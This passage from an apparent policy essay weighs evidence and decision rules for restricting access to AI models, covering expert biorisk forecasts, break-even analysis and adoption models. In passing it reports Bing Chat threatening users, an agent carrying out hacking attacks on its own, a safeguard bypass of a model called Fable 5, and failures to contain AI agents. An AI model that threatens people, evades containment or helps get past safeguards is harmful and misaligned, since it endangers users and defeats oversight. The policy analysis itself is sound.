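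Access limits and DNA screening could contribute to that total in very different proportions. If each would remove two thirds of the added risk on its own, and their effects multiply, together they remove 1 − (1/3)², or about 89%. The total is almost the same if screening alone removes 85% and access limits alone remove 30%. In a country that already screens DNA orders, access limits would remove a further 22% of the original added risk in the first case, but only 4.5% in the second. An official who cited the fall from 1.25% to 0.4% as evidence for restricting AI models would also be crediting the restrictions with the effect of DNA screening.

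The forecasts also don't isolate the effect of these policies. Governments that require closed weights and DNA screening would probably take biological threats seriously in other ways too, for instance by spending more on detecting outbreaks. Respondents may have lowered their forecasts partly because they expected those other measures.

### How good are the forecasters?

Most participants in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the best virologists on the laboratory test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. The median expert's answers imply that the risk should then have been closer to 1.5% than 0.3%.

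A later panel did not reach that conclusion. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people after August 2025, the median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. These were different people, and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the result suggests that people may overestimate how much a test score would alarm them. This is a reason to treat conditional forecasts, including the encouraging ones about safeguards, with some caution.

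Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the result of the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI. The trial later produced a result, so the panel's predictions can be checked against it, which is rarely possible with forecasts of biological risk.

| Median forecast | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
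| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came much closer to the actual success rates, and Parry and colleagues conclude that they were the most accurate group. The ratio matters more for marginal risk, though, and the virologists' medians were closer to it. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory but expected AI to make less difference than the superforecasters did. With only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, neither comparison is strong evidence that one kind of forecaster is better.

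Specialists and superforecasters have also disagreed about the risk itself. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament generally gave lower probabilities of a biological catastrophe than specialists did. The gap was smallest for natural pathogens, at 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for specialists. One would expect this if both groups start from the historical record where there is one and use different assumptions where there isn't.

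Forecasters were too slow to expect high test scores and too quick to expect practical help for novices, so raising or lowering every forecast would not correct both known errors.

Forecasts of the disaster are almost impossible to score because such events are so rare. An observer who at first thought yearly risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely would be only 53% confident in the lower figure after ten years without an epidemic. Researchers therefore look at whether people who do well on questions that are settled quickly give different forecasts of the disaster. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the most accurate fifth put the risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel. The middle half of the panel ranged from 0.005% to 1%, so this difference is small compared with the spread of opinion.

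### Finding the source of a disagreement

Expert estimates are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who argue about whether an AI model is "too dangerous to release" may agree about what it can do but disagree about how many people would misuse it. If they both fill in the same risk model, they can see which of their estimates differ and whether any study could resolve the difference.

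Reviewers of Righetti's model gave 90% ranges that covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people able to make a virus, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic, and three for expected deaths. In Righetti's own baseline, most of the uncertainty came from how many trained biologists would want to attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, and more tests of AI models would do little to narrow either estimate.

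Asking for numbers can also expose a badly worded question, which might go unnoticed in an ordinary policy debate. On one step in the model, the specialists' and superforecasters' answers each formed two clusters. Some of this was real disagreement, but Righetti found that some respondents had interpreted the question differently. Righetti gave those answers little weight.

New evidence about the step in dispute can bring estimates closer together. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues showed 65 of their respondents the trial result and each other's forecasts. The median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed noticeably. Twenty-six respondents lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Some of the convergence may have come from seeing each other's forecasts, which can make a group agree without making it more accurate.

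The same respondents also said in advance how new trial results would change their forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median risk forecast would rise to 0.7%. So a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk, because laboratory work is only one of the obstacles. A regulator could use such forecasts to decide before a trial which result would justify a restriction, although the earlier panel's experience suggests that people don't always update as they said they would.

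### Simulating policies with language models

Expert panels are slow and can consider only a few policies at a time. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, propose using language models to search through many more. They tried the method on three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism.

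The method starts with short stories by GPT-4, each describing one of these harms about five years in the future. A language model rewrites each story as if a set of policies were in force, such as a rule that news publishers disclose their use of AI. Another model then rates how severe the harm is and how many people it affects in both versions. A search program looks for sets of policies that reduce these ratings, cost little and appeal to the public. The research team estimated the costs, and members of the public had suggested and rated the policies in earlier work.

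Barnett and colleagues checked the ratings against those of 109 people in the United States, who read 18 of the stories. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. The model is therefore a fair substitute for asking the public how bad a story sounds. Nobody checked the ratings against the results of real policies, and Barnett and colleagues state that the ratings measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction.

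This matters a great deal for access restrictions, which the study did not test. If a language model rewrites a story about a cyberattack to include a ban on the attacker's AI tool, the attacker may give up only because the model wrote the story that way. A different rewrite could have the attacker switch to an open-weight model within a day. The ratings would then differ because of an assumption about whether attackers switch tools, which is what an evaluator needs to find out.

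The search also needs human supervision. In two thirds of the runs where the researchers told it to ignore costs, the search selected at least one policy they considered legally or technically impossible. Barnett and colleagues write that such simulations should support decision-makers and never replace them. A run costs $60 to $180 and takes a couple of days, so officials could reasonably use one to find combinations of measures they had not considered. They would still need other evidence to estimate how much harm each combination would prevent.

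## How can a decision be made when the numbers are this uncertain?

Risk models and forecasts cannot give officials a firm probability. In Parry and colleagues' survey, even the middle half of the panel's estimates spanned a 200-fold range. Officials still have to decide, because waiting for a better number leaves the current rules in force. Two officials who accept the same evidence can reach different decisions if they use different rules for handling uncertainty.

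### Three rules applied to one choice

Suppose a developer can release a model openly, offer vetted access or withhold it. In arbitrary units, open release brings a benefit of 20, vetted access 14 and withholding 0. Open release would do 100 units of harm if the danger is serious and 2 if it is minor. Vetted access prevents 70% of that harm. Withholding prevents only 90%, because some attackers will find another model.

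The payoff is the benefit minus the remaining harm. For vetted access and a serious danger, it is 14 − 0.3 × 100 = −16.

| | Danger is serious | Danger is minor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | −80 | 18 | 70 |
| Vetted access | −16 | 13.4 | 6 |
| Withholding | −10 | −0.2 | 18.2 |

**Expected value** weights each payoff by its probability. If *p* is the probability that the danger is serious, the expected values are 18 − 98*p* for open release, 13.4 − 29.4*p* for vetted access and −0.2 − 9.8*p* for withholding. Open release is best if *p* is below about 6.7%, vetted access is best between about 6.7% and 69.4%, and withholding is best above that.

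Someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should therefore both choose vetted access. A disagreement between 3% and 10% matters more, because the threshold lies between them.

**The worst-case rule** compares only the worst payoff of each option and picks the least bad, which is withholding at −10. It needs no probabilities, and strict versions of the precautionary principle work similarly. But it would pick withholding even if the chance of serious danger were 1%, although withholding does only 6 units better than vetted access if the danger is serious and 13.6 units worse if it isn't.

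**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same situation. If the danger is serious, the best payoff is −10, so open release has a regret of 70 and vetted access a regret of 6. If it is minor, the best payoff is 18, so vetted access has a regret of 4.6 and withholding a regret of 18.2. Vetted access therefore has the smallest maximum regret. This rule also leaves out probabilities, but it counts lost benefits as well as disasters.

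### Changing one assumption

The 70% is the least certain number in the example, since it depends on how attackers respond.

| Harm that vetted access prevents | Vetted access has the highest expected value if *p* is | Worst-case choice | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.2% to 33.7% | Withholding | Withholding |
| 70% | 6.7% to 69.4% | Withholding | Vetted access |
| 80% | Above 5.6% | Vetted access | Vetted access |

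Under minimax regret, the choice changes to withholding if vetted access prevents less than about 58% of the harm. Under the worst-case rule, it changes to vetted access if vetting prevents more than 76%. The upper expected-value threshold also moves a lot, but the lower one moves only from 5.6% to 10.2%. Uncertainty about how well vetting works therefore affects the choice between vetting and withholding more than the choice between vetting and open release.

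Under minimax regret, the choice between two options can depend on whether a third is available, even if nobody would choose the third. Suppose vetted access prevents 60% of the harm. With all three options available, its largest regret is 16, against 18.2 for withholding, so the rule selects vetted access. If a new law then forbids open release, the largest regret of withholding falls to 13.4, because the best payoff it could miss is now smaller, and the rule selects withholding instead. In a political dispute, an official could therefore change the recommendation by adding an extreme option to the list.

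None of the three rules is safe to use alone. Expected value is the best starting point if the probability has some basis in evidence. Minimax regret is a useful check when the plausible probabilities lie on both sides of a threshold.

### Break-even analysis

An official who can't estimate how much harm a restriction prevents can instead calculate how much it would have to prevent to justify the lost benefit. In the example, moving from open release to vetted access loses 6 units of benefit and prevents 70% of the harm. The harm prevented equals the benefit lost when the expected harm from open release is 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 units, which is equivalent to the 6.7% threshold.

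US agencies use this method for security rules. The National Academies describe it as a fallback for when an agency cannot put a number or a monetary value on important benefits or costs. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations, issues the instructions. OMB replaced its 2003 guidance in 2023 but reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

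The Department of Homeland Security applied the method to a proposed programme for ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used in bombs. It used the human and property losses from the Oklahoma City bombing to calculate how often similar attacks would have to occur for the programme to be worth its cost.

The same calculation works for an AI restriction. Suppose a restriction costs legitimate users $50 million a month and is meant to stop an attack that would do $2 billion of damage. To break even, it has to prevent one such attack every 40 months. If it stops only half of these attacks, one would have to occur every 20 months without it. Officials who think attacks would be far less frequent than that should reject the restriction, unless it has other benefits. IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* gives a similar example in which officials reject a policy because it would have to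 make an attack about 100 times less likely.

A calculation based on one attack ignores the possibility that attackers will choose another target. *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) applies an insurance model covering thousands of attack scenarios to a proposed US rule on the documents that travellers from elsewhere in the Americas must show at land borders. In the model, expected terrorism losses are $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value assigned to deaths and injuries. The rule would have to reduce that risk by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would be 14% to 26%, and if it were twice as large, 3.5% to 6.6%.

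The insurance model left out government property, indirect economic losses and casualties other than employees, so the required reduction was probably lower than these figures suggest. But LaTourrette and Willis stress that a break-even analysis estimates only what a rule needs to achieve, not what it will achieve. Someone still has to judge whether checking documents could reduce terrorism by a tenth.

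The method can make it easier to compare measures. Stewart and Mueller, in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, consider cutting the US air marshal programme by 75%, to $300 million a year, and spending a little more on armed pilots and cockpit barriers. They estimate this would save about $860 million a year. Officials could then ask whether the marshals they would lose prevent that much more harm each year than the extra armed pilots and barriers would, which is a narrower question than what air marshals are worth.

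Break-even analysis is least helpful for the largest disasters. If the attack in the AI example would do $1 trillion of damage, the same restriction has to prevent only one attack every 1,667 years to break even. Almost any restriction can look worthwhile by that standard, and nobody can tell whether a restriction prevents one attack every 1,667 years or one every 50,000. The method works best when the required effect is clearly achievable or clearly unrealistic.

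Calculating a rule's break-even threshold also requires an estimate of its cost. The loss to legitimate users is uncertain, so it makes sense to calculate one threshold for a high cost and another for a low cost. An agency can do this without knowing how many attacks the rule will prevent, so the announcement of the November 2026 chip rule could have included such thresholds.

### Reporting a range

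In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski argues that policy analysts often give exact predictions that rest on assumptions with little support. His "law of decreasing credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. He recommends starting with the range of conclusions the data support under weak assumptions, even if it is wide, and then showing how each further assumption narrows it.

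Suppose a provider closes the accounts of 100 attackers who would each have done the same amount of harm. Investigators find that 40 gave up and 20 carried out their attacks with another model, but can't trace the other 40. The restriction prevented between 40% and 80% of the harm, depending on how many of the untraced attackers gave up. An analyst who assumes that they behaved like the others would report 67%. That assumption is doubtful, because attackers who are hard to trace may also be better at finding another model.

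Knowing that vetted access prevents between 40% and 80% of the harm is often enough for a decision. In the example with three options, vetted access has the highest expected value across that whole range if the probability of serious danger is between about 13% and 27%. An official who thinks the probability is 20% can therefore choose vetted access without finding the missing attackers. If the official thinks it is 50%, they need to find them, because withholding is better than vetted access if vetted access prevents 40% of the harm but worse if it prevents 80%.

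A 95% confidence interval reflects the chance variation from studying a limited number of people, so a larger sample makes it narrower. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from attackers who weren't traced. If a study included a million attackers and again traced 60% of them, the range would still be 40 percentage points wide.

Officials sometimes can't decide from a wide range of estimates alone, and they then need a decision rule. Giving them a single figure instead would only hide the fact that an analyst's assumption had determined the decision.

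### Options that hold up across many futures

Robust decision-making starts with the options and looks for the conditions under which each would fail. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book on long-term policy. Analysts simulate each option in many possible futures, often thousands, without first agreeing how likely each one is. They identify what the failures have in common, change the option to avoid them, and test it again.

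Suppose the harm from open release could be 2, 50 or 100 units, and vetted access could prevent 30%, 50% or 70% of it. The table lists the options that come within 10 units of the best one in each of the nine resulting futures.

| Harm from open release | Vetting prevents 30% | Vetting prevents 50% | Vetting prevents 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Open, vetted | Open, vetted | Open, vetted |
| 50 | Withholding | Vetted, withholding | Vetted, withholding |
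| 100 | Withholding | Withholding | Vetted, withholding |

Vetted access and withholding each do tolerably well in six futures, and open release does so in three. These counts are not probabilities, and an analyst could change them by adding more low-harm futures. The pattern of failures is more informative. Withholding fails when the danger is minor, and vetted access fails when the danger is large and the vetting is weak.

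The developer could therefore start with vetted access and switch to withholding the model if attackers get past the checks. That plan avoids much of the loss in both kinds of failure. It depends on the developer noticing the problem in time and being able to withdraw the model, which is possible only if the developer hosts it.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

An official needs less evidence for a decision that he or she can reverse. Suppose the payoffs in the original example accumulate evenly over ten months, and tests will show after one month whether the danger is serious. The probability of serious danger is 5%, so without the tests open release would have the highest expected value.

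| Choice for the first month | What the developer can do afterwards | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Nothing | 13.1 |
| Open a hosted model to everyone | Keep it open or withdraw it | 16.25 |
| Give vetted access to a hosted model | Open it, publish the weights or withdraw it | 16.13 |

On the same evidence, opening access at once is still slightly better than vetted access for a hosted model, but delaying can be justified for an open-weight release. Waiting a month with vetted access is then worth about 3 units, because the developer can avoid publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Publishing at once is better only if the probability of serious danger is below about 0.7%. Without the tests, the threshold would be 6.7%.

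Waiting has this value only if it brings useful information. If the tests provided none, we would lose a month of the difference between open and vetted access, about 0.1 units. If the tests took five months instead of one, publishing immediately would be better for any probability below about 3.3%.

The example makes hosted models look safer than they are. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack that has already happened, and a rival may have already copied some of the model's abilities through distillation. If most of the harm would come in the first month, being able to withdraw the model later is much less useful. Restrictions can also have permanent effects, for example when a foreign company builds its products around another supplier and never returns.

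### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slower adoption

Economists have built models of how quickly society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some sectors that use it cannot switch back. A sector should adopt it when

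**yearly gain from adopting > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back**

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is the dangerous kind, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The loss covers all later damage and the old technology's output, which the sector gives up.

Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*, the estimated probability that one will eventually happen. In one numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, *μ* is about 8.4%, and after 40 years it is about 3.3%. The least risky sectors should adopt AI first, and the others should follow as confidence in its safety grows.

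In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement slows adoption for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. It also makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the technology's very large future benefits. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

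These numbers depend on debatable assumptions. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it immediately gains nothing. At the slower growth rate, adoption begins only after about 18 years. If the new technology starts out 30% better, then under the same formula adoption begins at once and finishes after about 33 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values. They add that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation prevents misuse.

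The model also gives little support to short delays. With these numbers, a year without a disaster lowers *μ* only from 20% to 19.2%. A restriction of a few months is useful for learning only if people learn much faster than that, for instance from tests designed to find the danger.

The policy recommendations are closer to current AI restrictions. In the model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and bars high-risk sectors until a set date. A safeguard classifier that blocks hacking but allows ordinary programming separates uses in a similar way.

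### Gans's reply

Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that delaying adoption may prevent people from learning whether AI is harmful. In his model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage *d*. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses where AI is adopted, so the planner learns nothing if there is no adoption.

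Suppose *b* is 1, *d* is 4, and a payoff in the second period is worth 90% as much as one in the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*, or 25%. If the planner can learn through use and reverse the decision, the threshold rises to about 39%. At a 30% probability of harm, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that AI proves harmless and brings a benefit in the second period. That expected benefit is worth 0.63 in advance, which is more than the expected loss, so the trial is worthwhile.

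If adoption is irreversible, learning pulls the decision towards the middle. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 20% would adopt fully without learning, but should adopt at only about 69% when learning is possible. A planner who puts it at 27% would not adopt at all without learning, but should now adopt at about 45%. (These figures follow from the payoffs in Gans's January 2024 manuscript, where two of the printed solutions contain algebra slips.)

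Gans then compares learning through use with what he calls "lab learning", which doesn't require adoption. The table shows how each changes early adoption, relative to what a planner who can't learn at all would choose.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a moderate pessimist |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

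An optimist here is someone who would adopt without learning anything more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

### The assumption on which they part

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They call this a simplification and mention learning from early adoption as a subject for future work. In Gans's model, learning depends on use. Irreversibility is a disadvantage in both models, so the dispute is mainly about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

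Whether learning about a harm requires wide release probably depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. A laboratory test can't show how millions of students will change their habits. But testers can measure hacking skill on a simulated network, or uplift in a laboratory trial, without releasing the model to the public. The assumption that learning doesn't require wide release is more realistic for these abilities.

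Only real use can show how many people would attempt an attack. Vetted access reveals little about this, because the people who pass the checks are not the people whose behaviour is in doubt. It can still show whether a model is useful and how often its safeguards block legitimate work.

Learning through use also works poorly if the first sign of danger would be a catastrophe. Gans mainly considers harms that have precedents, including job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. A later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), recommends small-scale experiments to identify harms while the damage can still be limited. That is sensible for a hosted model but much harder for an open-weight model, because a developer can't publish weights on a small scale.

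### A limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator about the danger, and it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and revises it as information arrives. Below that maximum, the company chooses how far to scale.

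Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself. A company that takes more risk than society would like normally goes up to the limit. If it stops earlier, it probably has bad news or expects some soon, and in the model its caution benefits society too.

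Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof is one of the better theoretical arguments for expanding access in stages, as Anthropic did when it added partners to Project Glasswing. A regulator could limit the number of users and raise the limit as tests and repairs progress. The proof applies to a simplified world in which the technology is either good or bad and the regulator can enforce the limit. It also doesn't establish how high the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight.

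An adaptive limit is much less useful for open-weight models. Publishing the weights takes a model from restricted to nearly unlimited use in one step, so the regulator cannot tighten the limit later.

### When more testing is worth a delay

A test is worth running only if some possible result would change the decision. If the probability of serious danger in the original example is 15%, vetted access is the best choice, with an expected value of about 9.0. A perfect test would let the developer open the model if the danger is minor and withhold it if the danger is serious, which would raise the expected value to 13.8. No test can therefore be worth more than about 4.8 units.

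Real tests make mistakes, so suppose one raises an alarm in 80% of serious cases and 10% of minor ones. After an alarm, the probability of serious danger is about 59%, and vetted access is still best. Without an alarm, it is about 3.8%, and open release becomes best. The test raises the expected value by 1.6 units, from 9.0 to 10.6, before accounting for any delay.

If the developer withholds the model during the test, and the payoffs again accumulate over ten months, the delay is worthwhile only if it lasts less than about 1.3 months. If vetted users can keep working during the test, they lose nothing from the delay, and even a two-month test is worth about 1.3 units, minus the cost of running it. So testing while vetted users have access is usually better than making everyone wait, provided vetted access is already safe enough to be the best interim choice.

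A less accurate test may have no value for this decision. If it raised an alarm in 60% of serious cases and 30% of minor ones, the probability of serious danger would rise from 15% to 26% after an alarm and fall to 9% without one. Vetted access is the best option at both probabilities, so the developer should not delay anything for the test, even if it costs little. The test might still be worth running to improve the safeguards.

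Gans's model has a similar minimum for laboratory tests. With the earlier values of *b* and *d* and a 30% probability of harm, a test that finds no harm justifies adoption only if it would detect real harm at least 22% of the time. A few days of testing with limited access may not meet even that minimum.

Before ordering a delay, officials should write down which result would lead them to widen access and which would lead them to narrow it. If they can't name either, they can't justify the delay by the information it will produce, though it may still give defenders time to make repairs. The information from the 30-day review in the US executive order justifies the delay only if it can lead officials to change who gets a model or what safeguards it has. If the weights are about to be published, even a small chance of finding a serious danger can justify the wait, because a warning a month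 after publication would come too late to stop the release.

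## Who should supply the evidence, and can a restriction be designed to produce it?

Every decision rule needs estimates, and when the evidence for them is this thin, the outcome often depends on who bears the burden of proof. Gaps in the evidence favour release if a developer may release a model until a government shows that it is too dangerous, but they favour restriction if the developer must first show that the model is safe.

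### Open until someone shows an unacceptable risk

A guest essay in AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), argues that governments should permit powerful open-weight models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Under its proposal, governments would weigh that risk against the benefits of release and consider how certain the estimates are, so a frightening but speculative forecast would not be enough to justify a restriction.

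Its best argument is that restrictions prevent benefits nobody can count. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. If Meta had kept Llama private, nobody could have listed the versions that people would have made, so officials would have seen the danger they feared but very little of what they had given up.

The essay's premise that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages has become harder to defend, because by the following spring an agent had solved all of RAND's hacking challenges. That result doesn't prove that real attacks have increased much, but anyone who still thinks the advantage is negligible needs newer evidence.

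Waiting for proof is also risky when a developer can't undo a release. The essay acknowledges this and allows for a rule requiring developers to obtain outside tests before release, share the findings with a government testing centre and document their reasons for releasing the model. Developers would then have to supply some evidence first, but the government would still have to justify a ban.

Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the 2024 study of marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They think an intervention needs a stronger justification the more of three features it has:

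- It restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic had the first two features and arguably the third, since a cabinet secretary imposed it by letter. Voluntary pre-release testing ranks much lower on this scale.

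Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders have coped with powerful hacking tools before. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. They are freely available, and defenders became major users of them. But a fuzzer usually leaves a skilled person to work out how to exploit the failure, whereas the agent in RAND's retest carried out the attacks itself. The precedent is therefore better evidence about finding flaws than about attacks by unskilled people.

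Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting advanced models might help in the short run. Their main worry is that a government that wants to keep a capability from spreading will need ever stricter controls as open models catch up. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly argues that a strict regime of this kind would be ineffective and would damage freedom. These strong objections to a permanent ban have less force against a restriction that ends after three months.

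### When a demand for proof favours delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of proof favours inaction and benefits the companies that hold the data. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also uses tobacco, among other cases, to argue for more disclosure.

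Companies can also decide what outsiders learn. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A regulator who waits for evidence may therefore be waiting for documents that companies have good reason not to write.

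The paper also warns against relying on a good safety record, since the space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before breaking apart shortly after launch in 1986.

This argument supports access restrictions less than it seems to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. Most access restrictions are substantive, while the paper's case for acting without much evidence covers process rules, such as requirements to register a model or report an incident.

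Some measures are both process rules and access restrictions. A 30-day safety test, for example, is a process rule, but it also restricts access if nobody may use the model during the test.

### Rules that produce evidence

A third position is that policy should generate the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would do this, including independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, protection for whistleblowers, and a public version of each safety document. Sceptics of restrictions support the same aim. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call for making it a "first-rate policy goal" to reduce uncertainty.

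One objection is that the paperwork would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that large companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for OpenAI but a weaker one for a small laboratory that publishes open-weight models and has no compliance staff.

Another objection is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They answer that if it did, the evidence would have persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. This is mostly right, although officials can misread a disclosure or react to its most alarming sentence.

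Disclosure reveals only what developers know, and they don't know what attackers would have done under a different rule. Even if a company published every internal test, we would still know almost nothing about *s*, the share of added harm that a restriction prevents. Evidence about a restriction's effects therefore has to come partly from how officials and companies apply it.

### Precaution on both sides

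People often take the precautionary principle to mean that a government should act against a serious danger without waiting for proof. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that acting and not acting usually both carry dangers, so the principle can count against every option.

Precaution could support either admitting or excluding new Glasswing partners, since admitting a company risked a leak and excluding it left its systems less protected. An official who considers only one of these risks will think precaution clearly supports one choice.

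Supporters can reply that precaution should apply mainly to irreversible harm. This narrower version gives more guidance, because it counts heavily against publishing the weights of an untested model and less against opening access to a hosted one. But a patient's death after a preventable cyberattack is also irreversible, so the narrower version doesn't always favour restriction.

*Radical Optionality* objects that the principle offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it applies when the risks are uncertain. The paper proposes that governments prepare to regulate by building strong institutions, giving them flexible powers and making sure they get the information they need. Such preparation would be useful under almost any view of the risks, but it doesn't settle what to do about a model that is ready for release this week.

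A reasonable compromise is to assign the burden of proof according to who can supply the evidence and whether a mistake can be reversed. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should supply evidence first, because it can test them before release more easily than anyone else and can't correct an error afterwards. For a hosted model, officials could impose a short pause based on modest evidence but would need better evidence to extend it. The reason for both rules is that waiting is useful only if people learn something before an irreversible step.

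### The US report of July 2024

The US government considered these choices for open-weight models before the restrictions of 2026. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, compared restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring in its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* and advised the government to preserve the option of restricting some models later.

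NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results. Its reason, which still applies, was that even with a perfect forecast of model performance, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, collecting evidence could include compulsory audits and disclosures where appropriate.

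The fact sheet from NTIA (2024) limits the report's recommendation on open weights to "currently available systems", which meant the models of July 2024. The agency also admitted that it could offer little insight into future models. People who cite the report as a general endorsement of open weights therefore overstate its advice.

Since then, the models have improved a great deal and the policy has changed. President Trump revoked the Biden order that had commissioned the report, and Casper and colleagues warned in early 2025 that this might permanently stall a proposed rule on reporting models and computing power. By 2026 the government was restricting hosted models, but its review framework reportedly did not apply to open models that had already been released. The United States therefore still has no general restriction on open weights, but much of the monitoring that was supposed to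 make this safe depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

NTIA's approach would also have required officials to decide which findings justify a restriction. They have not made any such decision public.

### Secret and interested evidence

Secrecy can protect intelligence sources and hacking tests, but it also hides ordinary mistakes, such as a comparison with an outdated model. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies know the details of the US review framework. If that is right, the companies whose products the framework covers are also the ones best placed to criticise it.

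Developers can have reasons to overstate a product's danger as well as to understate it. A company that warns about its new model may gain a reputation for unusual ability, and a company with hosted models benefits if governments restrict open-weight competitors. Such companies' test results may still be accurate, but readers need enough detail to check them. After this year's failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, said that voluntary company reports had proven insufficient and called for mandatory incident reporting.

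Competitors have a stronger incentive to find faults, which makes their reports useful. Amazon, whose researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass, develops its own models but is also one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, so it had incentives both for and against finding fault. Its motives matter less than whether someone else could reproduce the result.

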